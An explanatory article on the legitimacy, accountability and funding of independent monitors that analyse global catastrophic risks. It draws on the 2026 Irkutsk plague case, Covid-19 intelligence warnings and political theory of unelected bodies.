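# Independent intelligence analysis of global catastrophic risk: legitimacy, accountability and institutional design

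## What independent intelligence analysis of catastrophic risk is

Intelligence analysis means collecting and weighing incomplete, often contested information to give decision-makers a judgement in time to act. States do most of it, through agencies that serve their own leaders. A small number of non-state bodies, or independent monitors, now apply the same methods to global catastrophic risk, meaning dangers that could kill a large share of humanity or wreck the systems it depends on, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters argue that state agencies view the world in terms of national rivalry, and that dangers to all of humanity need analysts who serve more than one country's interests. Critics reply that independent monitors are unelected, that few people could punish them for their mistakes, and that a handful of donors may steer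 them.

### One death, three kinds of analyst

On 2 October 2026, a 28-year-old laboratory technician at a plague research institute near Irkutsk, in Siberia, died of severe pneumonia. Russian media and regional officials suspected pneumonic plague, a lung infection that spreads between people through the air. According to Contagion Live's *Russian Lab Worker Dies in Suspected Pneumonic Plague Case* (2026), the federal health agency Rospotrebnadzor said the cause of the pneumonia was unknown and her samples contained no microbe linked to her work. Officials in any country had reason to ask whether a pandemic was starting.

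The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the death from the press. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) describes what followed. WHO asked Russia's national focal point, the office that each state designates for outbreak reporting, to verify the press reports. Russian officials confirmed the death, denied any safety breach in the laboratory, and reported that all her contacts had tested negative for high-threat pathogens and stayed free of symptoms. WHO then published a public notice stating that it had identified no evidence of continuing transmission, based on the information Russia had provided, and that the missing diagnosis was a key uncertainty. WHO serves all its member states and publishes openly, but its main source in this case was the government with the most to lose from an unfavourable finding.

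The treaty on outbreak reporting, the International Health Regulations, builds in that dependence. Under Article 6 of the amended Regulations, as published by the Council of the EU, each state assesses events on its own territory and must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing that assessment. For the most serious events, WHO convenes a panel of experts, the Emergency Committee, to advise the Director-General, who is elected by governments and makes the decision. The committee met on 17 November 2026 over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that had by then reached 11,613 confirmed cases. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that the Director-General followed the committee's advice a day later and determined that the international emergency continued.

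Sentinel, a small non-profit forecasting team, assessed the Irkutsk death using only published reports. Its forecasters put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next twelve months at 0.7% (range 0.1% to 2.0%). The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reproduced the forecast in *Top Forecasters On The Plague*, along with the reasons for it: no known further cases, quick isolation of contacts, and antibiotics that usually contain plague. The forecasters can be held to this figure because anyone can check it a year later. But it covers only part of what worried people. The forecasters acknowledged that the technician might have died of a different disease, and a pandemic of another pathogen would not add to the count of plague deaths.

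The US government gave the public much less. The State Department said on 4 October that it was aware of a possible plague death. *US Monitors Suspected Plague Case In Russia* (Raufoglu) reported that some American political figures wanted sweeping travel restrictions involving Russia. Any assessment by American intelligence agencies would have gone to people in government, not the public, and the early weeks of Covid-19 show more clearly how this works. The National Center for Medical Intelligence (NCMI), a unit of the US Defense Department, supplies pandemic warning to senior government leaders, a defence official told The Washington Times (2020). Its director said it does not as a practice comment publicly on specific intelligence. On 24 January 2020 NCMI judged that the new coronavirus had "a roughly even chance" of becoming a global pandemic within four months. Adam Schiff, then chairman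 of the House Intelligence Committee, disclosed the wording in a summary of the committee's later inquiry. The executive branch refused to give even the committee the relevant articles from the president's daily brief.

### From tasking to dissemination

The US Intelligence Community (IC), which consists of 18 organisations, describes its work as a cycle. Its public guide, *How the IC Works*, lists the stages as planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. In practice the work is less orderly, and analysts often go back for more material halfway through. Distinguishing the stages is still useful because somebody has power over the result at each one.

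Planning includes tasking, which covers what questions analysts work on and who chooses them. In the United States, the president, the president's advisers, the National Security Council and the major departments set the priorities. This step went slowly in the winter of 2019–20. An NCMI analyst entered a public alert about Wuhan into a tracking tool on 31 December, but the first formal tasking across the intelligence community to step up collection came on 29 January. According to Schiff, the agencies could not answer key questions from policymakers in those weeks because they had not redirected their clandestine collection fast enough. An independent monitor chooses its own questions, so it can start work the same day, but nobody outside it has agreed that those questions are the right ones.

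Collection means gathering raw material from human sources, intercepted signals, satellites or the press, and processing turns that material into something an analyst can read. The alert that NCMI logged came from ProMED, a disease-reporting service of the International Society for Infectious Diseases, and may well have been its public post *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019). Most of that post consists of two machine-translated Chinese news reports. For one, a reporter called the Wuhan health commission's hotline and confirmed that an urgent notice circulating online was genuine. The other gave official figures of 27 cases, seven of them critical.

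Analysis turns such material into a judgement. ProMED's moderator, who had worked on the SARS outbreak of 2003, added a comment in square brackets, which kept it separate from the translated reports. The moderator wrote that the chatter on social media recalled the rumours that had accompanied SARS, asked whether anyone had excluded legionellosis or tested for influenza, and requested the patients' demographics, their common contacts and a clinical description. This is close to what American analytic standards require of state analysts, who must separate evidence from assumption, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The moderator also misjudged the local government, crediting it with transparency days before police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues.

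State analysts' finished reports must also include judgements about what the information implies for the United States, so two services with the same facts may properly write different ones.

Dissemination is delivery to the client. *What is Intelligence* lists the clients named in US law: the president, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress. ProMED's post was available to anyone with an internet connection. Open release carries a risk of harm from spreading true information, which specialists call an information hazard. A detailed account of how a laboratory strain resists antibiotics would be an information hazard.

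Independent intelligence analysis resembles academic research, journalism and advocacy, but differs from each. Academic research on catastrophic risk has grown considerably over two decades, according to the literature review *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). Scholars choose questions whose answers add to general knowledge and publish when their reviewers are satisfied, whereas an intelligence analyst must answer in time for somebody's decision, with whatever evidence exists by then. Journalists mostly report what has happened and who will vouch for it, and seldom attach a probability to what comes next. Advocates start from a policy and look for support. In practice these roles overlap. Sentinel's passage on Irkutsk also suggested that readers consider buying protective equipment and think about good rural places to go. That may be sensible,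 but it is advice rather than analysis, and a reader who finds it alarmist may also discount the 0.7% figure.

### Open sources, and why the work left state hands

Most independent monitors rely on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence analysis that uses only information anyone may lawfully obtain or buy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, also requires in its *IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* that the information address specific intelligence priorities, requirements or gaps. By that definition, a newspaper article counts as OSINT only if it helps answer a question that somebody has set.

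Read strictly, the word "lawfully" in the definition excludes some of the evidence used in investigations that people commonly call open-source. For example, Bellingcat, an international collective of researchers, identified the Russian officers allegedly behind the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny by combining telephone, travel and residence data. According to RANE, a firm that sells geopolitical analysis to subscribers, some of that data was available for small fees to well-placed insiders.

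RANE's analysts, writing in 2021, also explained why the work had spread. Until the end of the Cold War, a few people and institutions held most useful secrets, and only state agencies could afford to pursue them. Since then, firms such as Maxar and Planet Labs have begun to sell high-resolution satellite pictures. Buyers can publish these, unlike pictures from classified satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's intelligence satellites, planned to buy more commercial pictures. Online data has also made information easier to obtain, so a volunteer or a moderator abroad can read a provincial health notice on the evening it appears. State services have been slow to adapt. They have used open sources since 1941, largely by translating the foreign press, and CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* found that they had yet to decide where OSINT should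 sit within their organisation.

Language models then reduced the work of reading the news. Sentinel parses millions of news items a week, using language models for the initial sorting and forecasters to estimate the probabilities. In a more extreme example from the Irkutsk case, a website, Plague News' *Plague outbreak in Irkutsk region, Russia* (2026), was within days presenting itself as an independent monitor of the outbreak, with machine-written summaries drawn from 2,239 reports in 48 hours. On 5 October its front page showed 189 suspected cases in hospital, a number given in 169 of 230 reports. News outlets copy one another, so agreement among their reports is weak confirmation, and Russia later told WHO that there were no further linked cases of severe pneumonia. The site did warn readers that its summary relied on official Russian statements. Anyone can now collect reports on this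 scale, even without an editor who takes responsibility for the result.

RANE's analysts doubted that outsiders would ever match the overall capabilities of official agencies, which can collect secret information and protect it. They added that private groups lack the agencies' formal procedures against bias, and that amateur investigators had named the wrong people after several violent incidents. The assessment predates the wide use of language models, which have reduced the effort needed to read large amounts of text but do not provide access to closed laboratories.

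In 2022, Congress defined global catastrophic risk in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and reserved the term existential risk for outcomes that end in human extinction. Its examples of catastrophic risks include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The same law requires the government to assess these risks and report after one year, then every ten years. That interval may suit supervolcanoes, but it gives no warning of an outbreak. Congress also named officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies for the government to consult, but did not include the Director of National Intelligence.

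### State, intergovernmental, commercial and non-profit bodies

The bodies that watch for catastrophic risks differ chiefly in who funds them and who can set their questions. NCMI is a state body that is funded by taxpayers and serves American leaders. WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence is intergovernmental. Its new strategy, which WHO (2026) announced in October, aims for every country to be able by 2030 to detect and understand an emerging health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. RANE is commercial and reserves much of its analysis for subscribers. Sentinel is a non-profit that asks the public for donations, names its forecasters, and gives its weekly brief to anyone who signs up.

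Some non-state analysts have close ties to the state. In 2025, companies that sell analysis of public and commercial data, including Babel Street and Graphika, joined former officials in urging Congress to keep measures that support intelligence agencies' use of open sources (Defense One, 2025). A firm whose best customer is an intelligence service may hesitate to contradict it. The payer's mandate also affects which dangers an analysis emphasises. The World Academy of Art and Science compared global risk reports and found that insurers stressed new liabilities, intelligence services stressed security and development organisations stressed human welfare. Some risks appeared in only some of the reports. An independent monitor's mandate would also create blind spots, though perhaps different ones.

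### Being right, being believed and being answerable

A body has normative legitimacy when it has a good claim on people's attention, whether or not they recognise that claim. It has sociological legitimacy when the people it addresses accept it as a rightful source. It is accountable when it must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A body can easily have one of these properties without the others.

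NCMI's warning of January 2020 rested on expertise and a public mandate, and deserved a hearing. Schiff concluded that the centre lacked the profile to command attention because it sat deep inside the Defense Department, and that the agencies' mounting alarm failed to move President Trump. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, by contrast, was widely accepted even though there was little structure to hold its head accountable. A single activist ran it from Britain with a network of contacts in Syria, and in the first years of the civil war the media, and even intelligence agencies, cited its casualty figures more than any others. RANE reports that he was widely known to oppose the government in Damascus and was criticised for allegedly slanting reports towards the opposition.

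State services have plenty of such structure. Congressional committees, inspectors general and a special court oversee the American agencies, although the missing presidential briefs show that an overseer's request can be refused. These bodies serve Americans, and a resident of Lagos or Jakarta, whom a pandemic threatens just as much, has no standing before any of them.

### Four claims

The case for an independent monitor depends on four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

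The case for independent analysis first requires that rivalry between states distorts what their intelligence services look for, conclude or release. Part of this distortion is politicisation, which means shaping intelligence judgements, or their release, to suit policy. In *A system under stress*, a 2026 report from the Global Challenges Foundation, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape argue that geopolitical tension and resurgent nationalism push states into competition and unilateral action, and they call for early warning as part of governance. But their argument concerns governments in general and leaves open whether the analysts inside a service go wrong. Covid-19 is a difficult case because, by Schiff's account, the analysts were warning clearly by late January 2020. He attributes the failures to slow collection, a culture that ranked disease among the "soft" threats, and a president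 who did not act. Schiff was a political opponent of that president and had reason to stress his inaction. Rivalry may explain why services built to watch adversaries ranked disease so low, but Schiff's summary does not establish this.

Outsiders must also be able to do the work well enough. ProMED's alert reached the state's own analysts in December 2019, which is good evidence that outsiders can notice things early. Judging how an outbreak will develop is harder, and finding out what a government has decided to hide is harder still. But outsiders need not match a state service, because a weaker judgement that everyone can read may be more useful to most of the world than a stronger one that only a president sees.

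Somebody must also be able to hold the monitor to account. Voters cannot dismiss it, and no legislature controls its budget. Published forecasts help because outsiders can score them, but a bad score has consequences only if someone with power over the monitor cares about it.

Lastly, an independent monitor must be able to take money and data without capture, which means skewing its questions or findings towards the interests of its funders, data suppliers or subjects. This requirement can conflict with accountability, because the people best placed to punish an unelected body are usually those who pay for it. When a donor withdraws a grant, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reason was careless work or an unwelcome finding.

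## What political theory asks of a body nobody elected

Political theorists developed their standards of legitimacy and accountability for bodies with formal powers, such as trade organisations, development banks and the agencies of the European Union (EU). An independent monitor has no such powers, so it cannot fine a government, close a border or order a quarantine. How far the standards apply to it depends on how much its published judgements can affect what others do.

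In an imagined case, a monitor publicly reports an 80% probability that a named state is hiding an outbreak of a dangerous respiratory disease. Its evidence is satellite pictures of crowded hospitals, official procurement notices, and messages from two doctors it cannot name. Within two days, neighbouring governments close their borders, airlines cancel flights and the country's currency falls. No voter, parliament or treaty gave the monitor authority to set off these events.

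### A right to rule and a claim to attention

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines normative legitimacy as the right to rule, which covers making rules and rewarding compliance or penalizing noncompliance. An institution has that right if its officials are morally justified in issuing rules, and if the people subject to the rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow them or at least not to interfere. Such reasons hold whatever people think of a particular rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule that seems pointless.

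A monitor makes no rules, so it needs only a good claim on people's attention. The idea of a content-independent reason still applies, because few readers of the outbreak finding can interpret a satellite picture or telephone a hospital in the accused country. They have to decide whether to believe the finding from what they know about the monitor. But unlike a club member, who is bound by a rule even if they think it foolish, a reader who obtains better evidence should drop the monitor's finding at once.

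Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards. They argue that state consent cannot make an institution legitimate, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto, and in the outbreak case the government hiding patients would have the most reason to use it. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but weak democracies often cannot realistically refuse, the chain of delegation from voter to international official is very long, and democratic governments tend to disregard foreigners. Global democracy is not available, because the world has no public that habitually debates common questions and no political structure for deciding them.

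Their own proposal, the Complex Standard, has three parts. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should also meet three substantive criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- Comparative benefit: no feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits.
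- Institutional integrity: there is no gross gap between its conduct and its own procedures and goals. Their example of failure is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, where more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

The more of these criteria an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The last part of the standard is what Buchanan and Keohane call epistemic virtues. An institution must produce reliable information, give its current overseers what they need in a form they can use, and let outsiders contest the terms of its accountability, including who the overseers should be. Keohane later adapted these standards to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, which is closer to the conditions in which a monitor works.

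The standard gives a mixed result when applied to a monitor. Democratic states consent to the monitor only in the weak sense that their laws allow it to exist. To meet the comparative benefit criterion, it has to add something to WHO notices and the press, which it might do by publishing a probability before any government has confirmed a case. Integrity is the easiest criterion for outsiders to check. If a monitor promises to correct its errors prominently but then edits a web page without saying so, readers have good reason to distrust the rest of its work.

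Buchanan and Keohane think that international institutions can be legitimate only if outside groups, which they call "external epistemic actors", gather information about the institutions, check it and put it into usable form. Officials have a reason to behave well if they do not know what outsiders have found or when somebody will piece it together. A body that watched how WHO and its member states handle outbreaks would be one of these groups. But the argument depends on many such groups with different interests and gives no special authority to any one of them, so a monitor that dominated its field would also need outside groups to check it.

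### Speaking without a mandate

The democratic objection is serious. Closing a border deprives people of wages and medical care, and sometimes people die as a result. When a government closes a border, at least its own citizens can vote that government out. In the outbreak case, the monitor prompted the closures, but nobody on either side of any border chose it or can instruct or replace it. Expertise and good intentions do not make up for this lack of public control, since any self-appointed guardian can claim both.

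*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two models of who may hold the powerful accountable. The delegation model gives that right to the people who entrusted them with power, and the participation model gives it to the people their actions affect. In a national democracy, voters are both, so an election satisfies both models. In world politics, the two groups are different. The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, while its critics want it to answer to the poor people its policies affect, so each side can accuse the other of being unaccountable.

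A monitor fails the delegation test, but so do most other actors. Grant and Keohane note that states, multinational firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) all gained international power without authorisation from anyone remotely representative of the world's population. The participation model is hard to apply because, if being affected by a decision gave people a right to take part in it, everyone who buys petrol could claim a say in the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. Few people think of themselves as members of a global public. In surveys across 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15% of respondents identified mainly with their continent or with the world.

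No body could obtain a mandate from humanity, so the lack of one does not by itself disqualify a monitor. But without a mandate, a monitor cannot claim to speak for humanity. It can report that patients are dying in secret if it has evidence, but it cannot declare that the world demands an inspection, because it represents no constituency.

The main reply to the objection goes further and holds that a body that only informs needs less authorisation than one that commands. In a version of this argument, Grant and Keohane say that an NGO's power usually consists of supplying information and shaping opinion. Because an NGO depends on its reputation and funding and cannot coerce anyone, a lack of formal accountability is less likely to lead to serious abuse than it would be in a state. The government that closed the border after the monitor's finding could also have checked the evidence, waited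 or ignored the finding.

This reply holds only to the extent that those who act on the monitor's findings judge them independently. A large state with its own satellites and epidemiologists can test the outbreak finding, but a small neighbour with neither may feel that it has to close the border, because waiting could be disastrous. Currency traders can have reason to sell without believing the finding, if they expect others to sell. If the monitor had alleged that the disease was a weapon, an army might have moved before anyone checked. If an insurer or ministry wrote the monitor's alert level into a contract or regulation, so that a given level automatically triggered a payment or travel ban, the monitor's analysts would in effect be issuing commands.

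Grant and Keohane acknowledge that the lack of formal accountability becomes more serious as NGOs grow stronger and keep their credibility even when they make false or prejudicial claims. Greenpeace's 1995 overestimate of the oil on board Shell's Brent Spar installation badly damaged Shell's reputation before an independent body broadly confirmed the company's figure. A monitor can therefore rely less on this reply as it gains people's trust.

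A monitor should therefore need more authorisation when a finding is likely to have larger effects or is harder to check. It needs little to publish a weekly probability for plague deaths, as Sentinel did after Irkutsk, and far more to accuse a named government partly on the basis of secret sources. The reply also covers only findings. A monitor that tells neighbouring states to close their borders has begun to make policy and can no longer say that it merely informs.

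### Why openness is not yet accountability

By the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a monitor that publishes its evidence and forecasts is transparent, but publishing alone does not make it accountable. Accountability requires (1) a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the account, in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its conduct, the forum can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would drop the last element. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely giving out information. The consequences may be informal, such as a ruined public reputation.

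Publishing forecasts is therefore not enough to make the monitor accountable, because no particular forum has the task of reading them and the monitor owes nobody an explanation. Consulting people in poorer countries about which dangers to study is not enough either, because it happens before a decision, and accountability means answering for the decision afterwards.

The objection that no forum can sanction a monitor is therefore more serious than the objection that nobody elected it. Many judges are unelected too, but a higher court can overturn their rulings. Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability that already operate in world politics, leaving out elections because no global institution holds them. The right-hand column of the table shows what each mechanism would amount to for an independent monitor.

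| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | What it amounts to for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders, on their subordinates | The director can dismiss an analyst, but outsiders have no part in it |
| Supervisory | States, on the multilateral bodies they oversee | Nothing, unless the monitor gives an outside board power over it |
| Fiscal | Funders, on those they fund | Donors can demand reports and end grants |
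| Legal | Courts | Judges can apply laws against fraud or libel where they have jurisdiction |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Subscribers cancel and small donors give elsewhere |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Other analysts stop sharing data or citing findings |
| Public reputational | Peers and the general public | Journalists and officials stop listening |

Grant and Keohane find that NGOs face mainly the last three. These can work well against a small organisation that depends on the goodwill of others, but less well where few people can check the findings. If only three groups can interpret one kind of satellite data, they may value each other's cooperation too much to criticise one another in public.

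A monitor could create a stronger forum for itself, since Bovens accepts that an obligation may be self-imposed, as with voluntary audits. Bovens also describes ombudsmen and audit offices that have few powers of enforcement but report to a minister or a parliament that has them, and calls this diagonal accountability. A monitor could copy it by appointing an outside reviewer to investigate complaints and publish verdicts. The monitor's charter would oblige the board to remove an editor or suspend a line of work after a sufficiently bad verdict. Because an organisation that writes its own charter can also rewrite it, any amendment would have to require the agreement of someone outside the organisation.

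The forum would also need to know whom to question, which is difficult when many people contribute to a finding. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The outbreak finding might have passed through a language model that sorted news reports, a contractor who read the satellite pictures, several forecasters and an editor. Punishing all the staff would be unfair, and blaming only the organisation might change nothing. The monitor could reduce the problem by naming one editor to answer for each finding and recording each contribution.

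Review before publication may prevent a mistake, but it gives no redress to anyone if the mistake gets through. Grant and Keohane contrast the American president's veto, which can stop a decision in advance, with impeachment, which punishes misconduct afterwards. A second team that tries to refute the outbreak finding before its release acts like a veto.

How good these arrangements are depends on what they are for. Bovens distinguishes three purposes: popular control, preventing abuse of power, and helping organisations to learn. A panel that scores forecasts could help analysts learn much while giving the public no control. Severe penalties could deter abuse but also lead analysts never to commit to a judgement. A body with no electorate will find popular control the hardest of the three to provide, so its designer would do better to concentrate on the other two.

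### What donors can buy

The fiscal mechanism can usually close a monitor faster than any of the other six, which strengthens the objection that philanthropy lets the rich buy public influence. The political theorists Rob Reich and Emma Saunders-Hastings have examined this problem in large-scale giving generally. A billionaire has one vote like everybody else, but by funding a monitor can influence which dangers ministers in many countries read about. If a donor pays for ten analysts to study engineered pandemics and none to study the collapse of food supplies, readers will absorb the donor's ranking of the world's dangers even if every report is accurate. Where gifts receive tax relief, other taxpayers help pay for this influence.

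Voters can replace the people who control a state agency's budget, but they have no such power over a private donor. That difference remains even though, as defenders can fairly reply, every analyst is paid by someone, and universities and newspapers have done honest work with private fortunes. Donors may be demanding overseers, but that doesn't help much. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, and that this kind of accountability can perpetuate an institution's defects. A monitor that answers to three foundations has the same problem.

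A more promising answer is to separate the power to withdraw money from the power to choose questions. Several donors could commit unearmarked funds for a set number of years, while somebody else chose the questions. A donor could still leave at the end of that period, but could not easily reward or punish a particular finding. The monitor could also publish the questions it considered and turned down, since bias in choosing questions is visible only across many choices. These rules would reduce donors' influence but would not make it democratic, because a few wealthy people would still decide whether the monitor existed.

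### Whose idea of catastrophe

If donors do not choose the questions, the analysts probably will, which raises an objection about who they are. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that scholars of existential risk still lack adequate methods, and that the ones they use now could do more harm. They develop the case in a later version, published as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). They mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the field's founding and most influential school. It combines three beliefs. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. Transhumanism sees value in moving beyond present human biology. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the very long-run future.

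These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers supplied the field's standard definitions, includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that by this definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if it had died out in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would agree. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 World Transhumanist Association members, 90% of respondents were male. Cremer and Kemp add that research centres cluster around a few elite universities and that wealthy funders often also hold advisory positions.

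Cremer and Kemp reject the defence that scholars of existential risk are only exploring ideas and have no power over anyone. They note that the term "existential risk" had already appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and that a think-tank was passing the advice of prominent scholars in the field to the British government. Advice that reaches governments creates what they call response risk, the danger that a recommended remedy does more harm than good.

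Much of this criticism concerns the definition of existential risk, which a monitor can avoid by counting deaths and failed systems instead of lost future value. The outbreak finding, for example, does not depend on any view about posthumans. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend separating the study of catastrophe from the ethics of what makes a future good, and they accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. Defenders of expert-led work also argue that consensus and voting favour dangers people already know about. A body that followed public opinion would tend to miss neglected dangers, and finding those is a large part of its purpose.

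Value judgements still enter the work in less obvious ways. Somebody must choose between monitoring a threat with a 1% chance of killing a billion people and one with a 50% chance of killing ten million, and must decide how confident analysts should be before they accuse a government. With a low threshold, analysts catch more outbreaks early but expose more innocent countries to border closures. Virologists and forecasters have no special competence to make either choice.

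It would make sense for specialists to make the estimates and for a wider group to decide on tasking and thresholds. Cremer and Kemp favour deliberative democratic processes, and a panel drawn by lot from several countries could apply this idea. The panel would hear evidence and decide how many false alarms were tolerable, but it would not vote on whether a particular outbreak was real. The specialists who briefed it could still steer it, and its members might not agree on a threshold. Even so, their disagreement would be on the record, which is better than having a few colleagues set the threshold among themselves.

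### Whether good procedure can replace votes

Scholars of the EU have long argued over a related problem, because voters do not directly elect an EU government. In 1970 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, and output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work for the people. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns whether the process of governing between the two is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

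Results, participation and procedure can only partly substitute for one another. Better results can offset weak participation, and more participation can offset poor results. In Schmidt's view, however, good procedure, or "throughput", will hardly persuade the public to accept bad results or minimal participation, while corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure casts doubt on everything else. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, again describes throughput as indispensable but no substitute for the other two.

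A monitor has almost no input legitimacy, so it must rely on results. But the catastrophes it warns about are rare, and many years may pass before anyone can tell whether its warnings are any good. Until then, outsiders will have to judge it by its procedure, which Schmidt thinks cannot make up for a lack of input legitimacy or results.

Buchanan and Keohane offer a partial solution by treating openness as evidence of qualities that outsiders cannot observe directly. If a seller will not let a buyer take a used car to a mechanic, the buyer has reason to suspect the car. Similarly, a monitor's willingness to let others inspect its methods is some evidence that its results are good, though weaker evidence than a track record. A monitor can provide further evidence by forecasting many smaller events whose outcomes will be known within months, although skill at those may not extend to rare disasters.

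Research on scientific advice adds a condition about the audience. Drawing on more than 30 case studies, David Cash and colleagues identified three attributes that information needs to influence decisions. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as salient if it is relevant to decision-makers' needs, credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, and legitimate if its production is fair and unbiased and takes account of the values, interests and concerns of different parties. Information needs enough of all three at once. Legitimacy in this sense describes a piece of information and how people produced it, so it is much narrower than a right to rule. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* later used a similar trio of quality, relevance and legitimacy to study WHO's expert committees.

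The outbreak finding could easily have two of these attributes and lack the third. Epidemiologists might find it credible, and a neighbouring health ministry might need it urgently, but officials elsewhere might still dismiss it because every analyst involved came from countries hostile to the accused state. Recruiting analysts from more countries would help. Consulting more widely might make the finding fairer but also delay it by a week, too late to be of much use at the border.

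Volcanologists, whose alerts can also disrupt the lives of people who never asked for them, face similar difficulties. *Volcano alert level systems* reports Cash's finding that experts and decision-makers often disagree about what counts as reliable evidence, fair procedure and a proper description of uncertainty, and that institutions or procedures are needed to link the two groups. A monitor should therefore agree with health ministries on what "80%" means and what kinds of evidence the ministries would accept before any alarm, while there is still time.

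### The hidden outbreak, from hearing to penalty

Before publication, the accused government has the first claim to be heard. It may know something the monitor doesn't, for example that a crowded hospital took in patients from another that closed for repairs. Its citizens would also suffer most of the harm from a mistake. These reasons don't depend on sovereignty, so they apply even to a state that systematically violates its citizens' rights, whose consent Buchanan and Keohane give no weight. WHO sought the government's account over Irkutsk, but it could rely on a treaty, whereas a government may ignore a letter from a non-profit.

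A hearing is also risky, because a guilty government could use the time to move patients and look for the two doctors. A reasonable compromise would be a short deadline, perhaps one day, with questions specific enough to answer but that reveal nothing about the sources. The monitor would then publish the government's reply next to its own finding.

People in the accused country who could lose their work or their supply of medicines also deserve a hearing, but nobody can consult them in a day. People across the border benefit from a faster decision, because each day of consultation may expose them to the disease. The monitor should therefore set the length of the delay long before any real case, in discussion with doctors' associations, traders and health ministries from several regions. They are more likely to settle on a fair length while none of them knows whether their own country will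 be the accused or the neighbour.

Once the monitor publishes a finding, donors can insist on reasons for it, and a court may be able to, but almost everyone else can only ask. The accused government can hold a press conference and a lorry driver stranded by a closed border can write an email, but the monitor has no obligation, in Bovens's terms, to answer either of them. It could create one by promising in its charter to answer written challenges within a fixed period, at least from the accused government, WHO and organisations that act for affected residents.

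The monitor could not disclose everything, because naming the doctors might put them in prison. Buchanan and Keohane argue for a very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency, and protecting a source is a good reason to rebut it. An outside reviewer could examine the doctors' messages in confidence and report whether they support a figure of 80%. The public would have to trust the reviewer, so the monitor should not be able to choose or dismiss the reviewer on its own.

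Suppose that inspectors later find no outbreak. If the monitor's probabilities are sound, about one in five of its findings at 80% will be wrong, so a single false alarm does not prove fault. Punishing the monitor for one would push analysts towards vague wording or silence. Grant and Keohane warn of this effect, noting that fear of bad publicity can discourage bold action that would save lives. After one case, the forum should ask about conduct: whether the monitor sought a reply, whether the pictures showed what it said they showed, and whether anyone suppressed a colleague's doubts. The forum can judge whether findings at 80% are right about four times in five only from a long series of them.

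If the reviewer found the monitor at fault, that finding could lead to a prominent correction, the editor's removal or a halt to accusations against named states. None of these would compensate an exporter whose goods rotted at the border. The exporter would bear that loss unless a court awarded damages or the monitor kept a compensation fund. The governments that closed their borders would have to answer for their own decisions, and those with the means to check the evidence could not pass all the blame to the monitor.

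The opposite error is harder to punish. Suppose the analysts had put the probability at 40%, below their threshold, and published nothing, and the disease had then spread. The victims would never have known there was an assessment to complain about. To hold a monitor to account for warnings it did not give, the forum needs a dated record of the monitor's unpublished judgements.

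## How national rivalry shapes state intelligence: archives, inquiries and official reports

State services keep dated records of their unpublished judgements, and governments eventually declassify some of them. Outsiders can then compare what analysts told their leaders with what turned out to be true. Such comparisons help to test the claim that rivalry between states distorts intelligence, which is where the case for an independent monitor begins. The claim combines four mechanisms:

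- Tasking by national priorities: leaders ask about dangers to their own country, so a danger to everyone may get little attention from anyone.
- Worst-case reading: analysts assume that a rival has done whatever it could have done.
- Secrecy: people who could spot a mistake never see the judgement or the evidence for it.
- Politicisation: officials bend findings, or their release, to suit policy.

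Worst-case reading of intelligence depends on having a rival, but national priorities, secrecy and politicisation do not. Rivalry strengthens the influence of national priorities and gives services a reason to hide their sources, though governments also keep secrets to avoid embarrassment at home, and politicisation can happen in a country with no foreign enemies.

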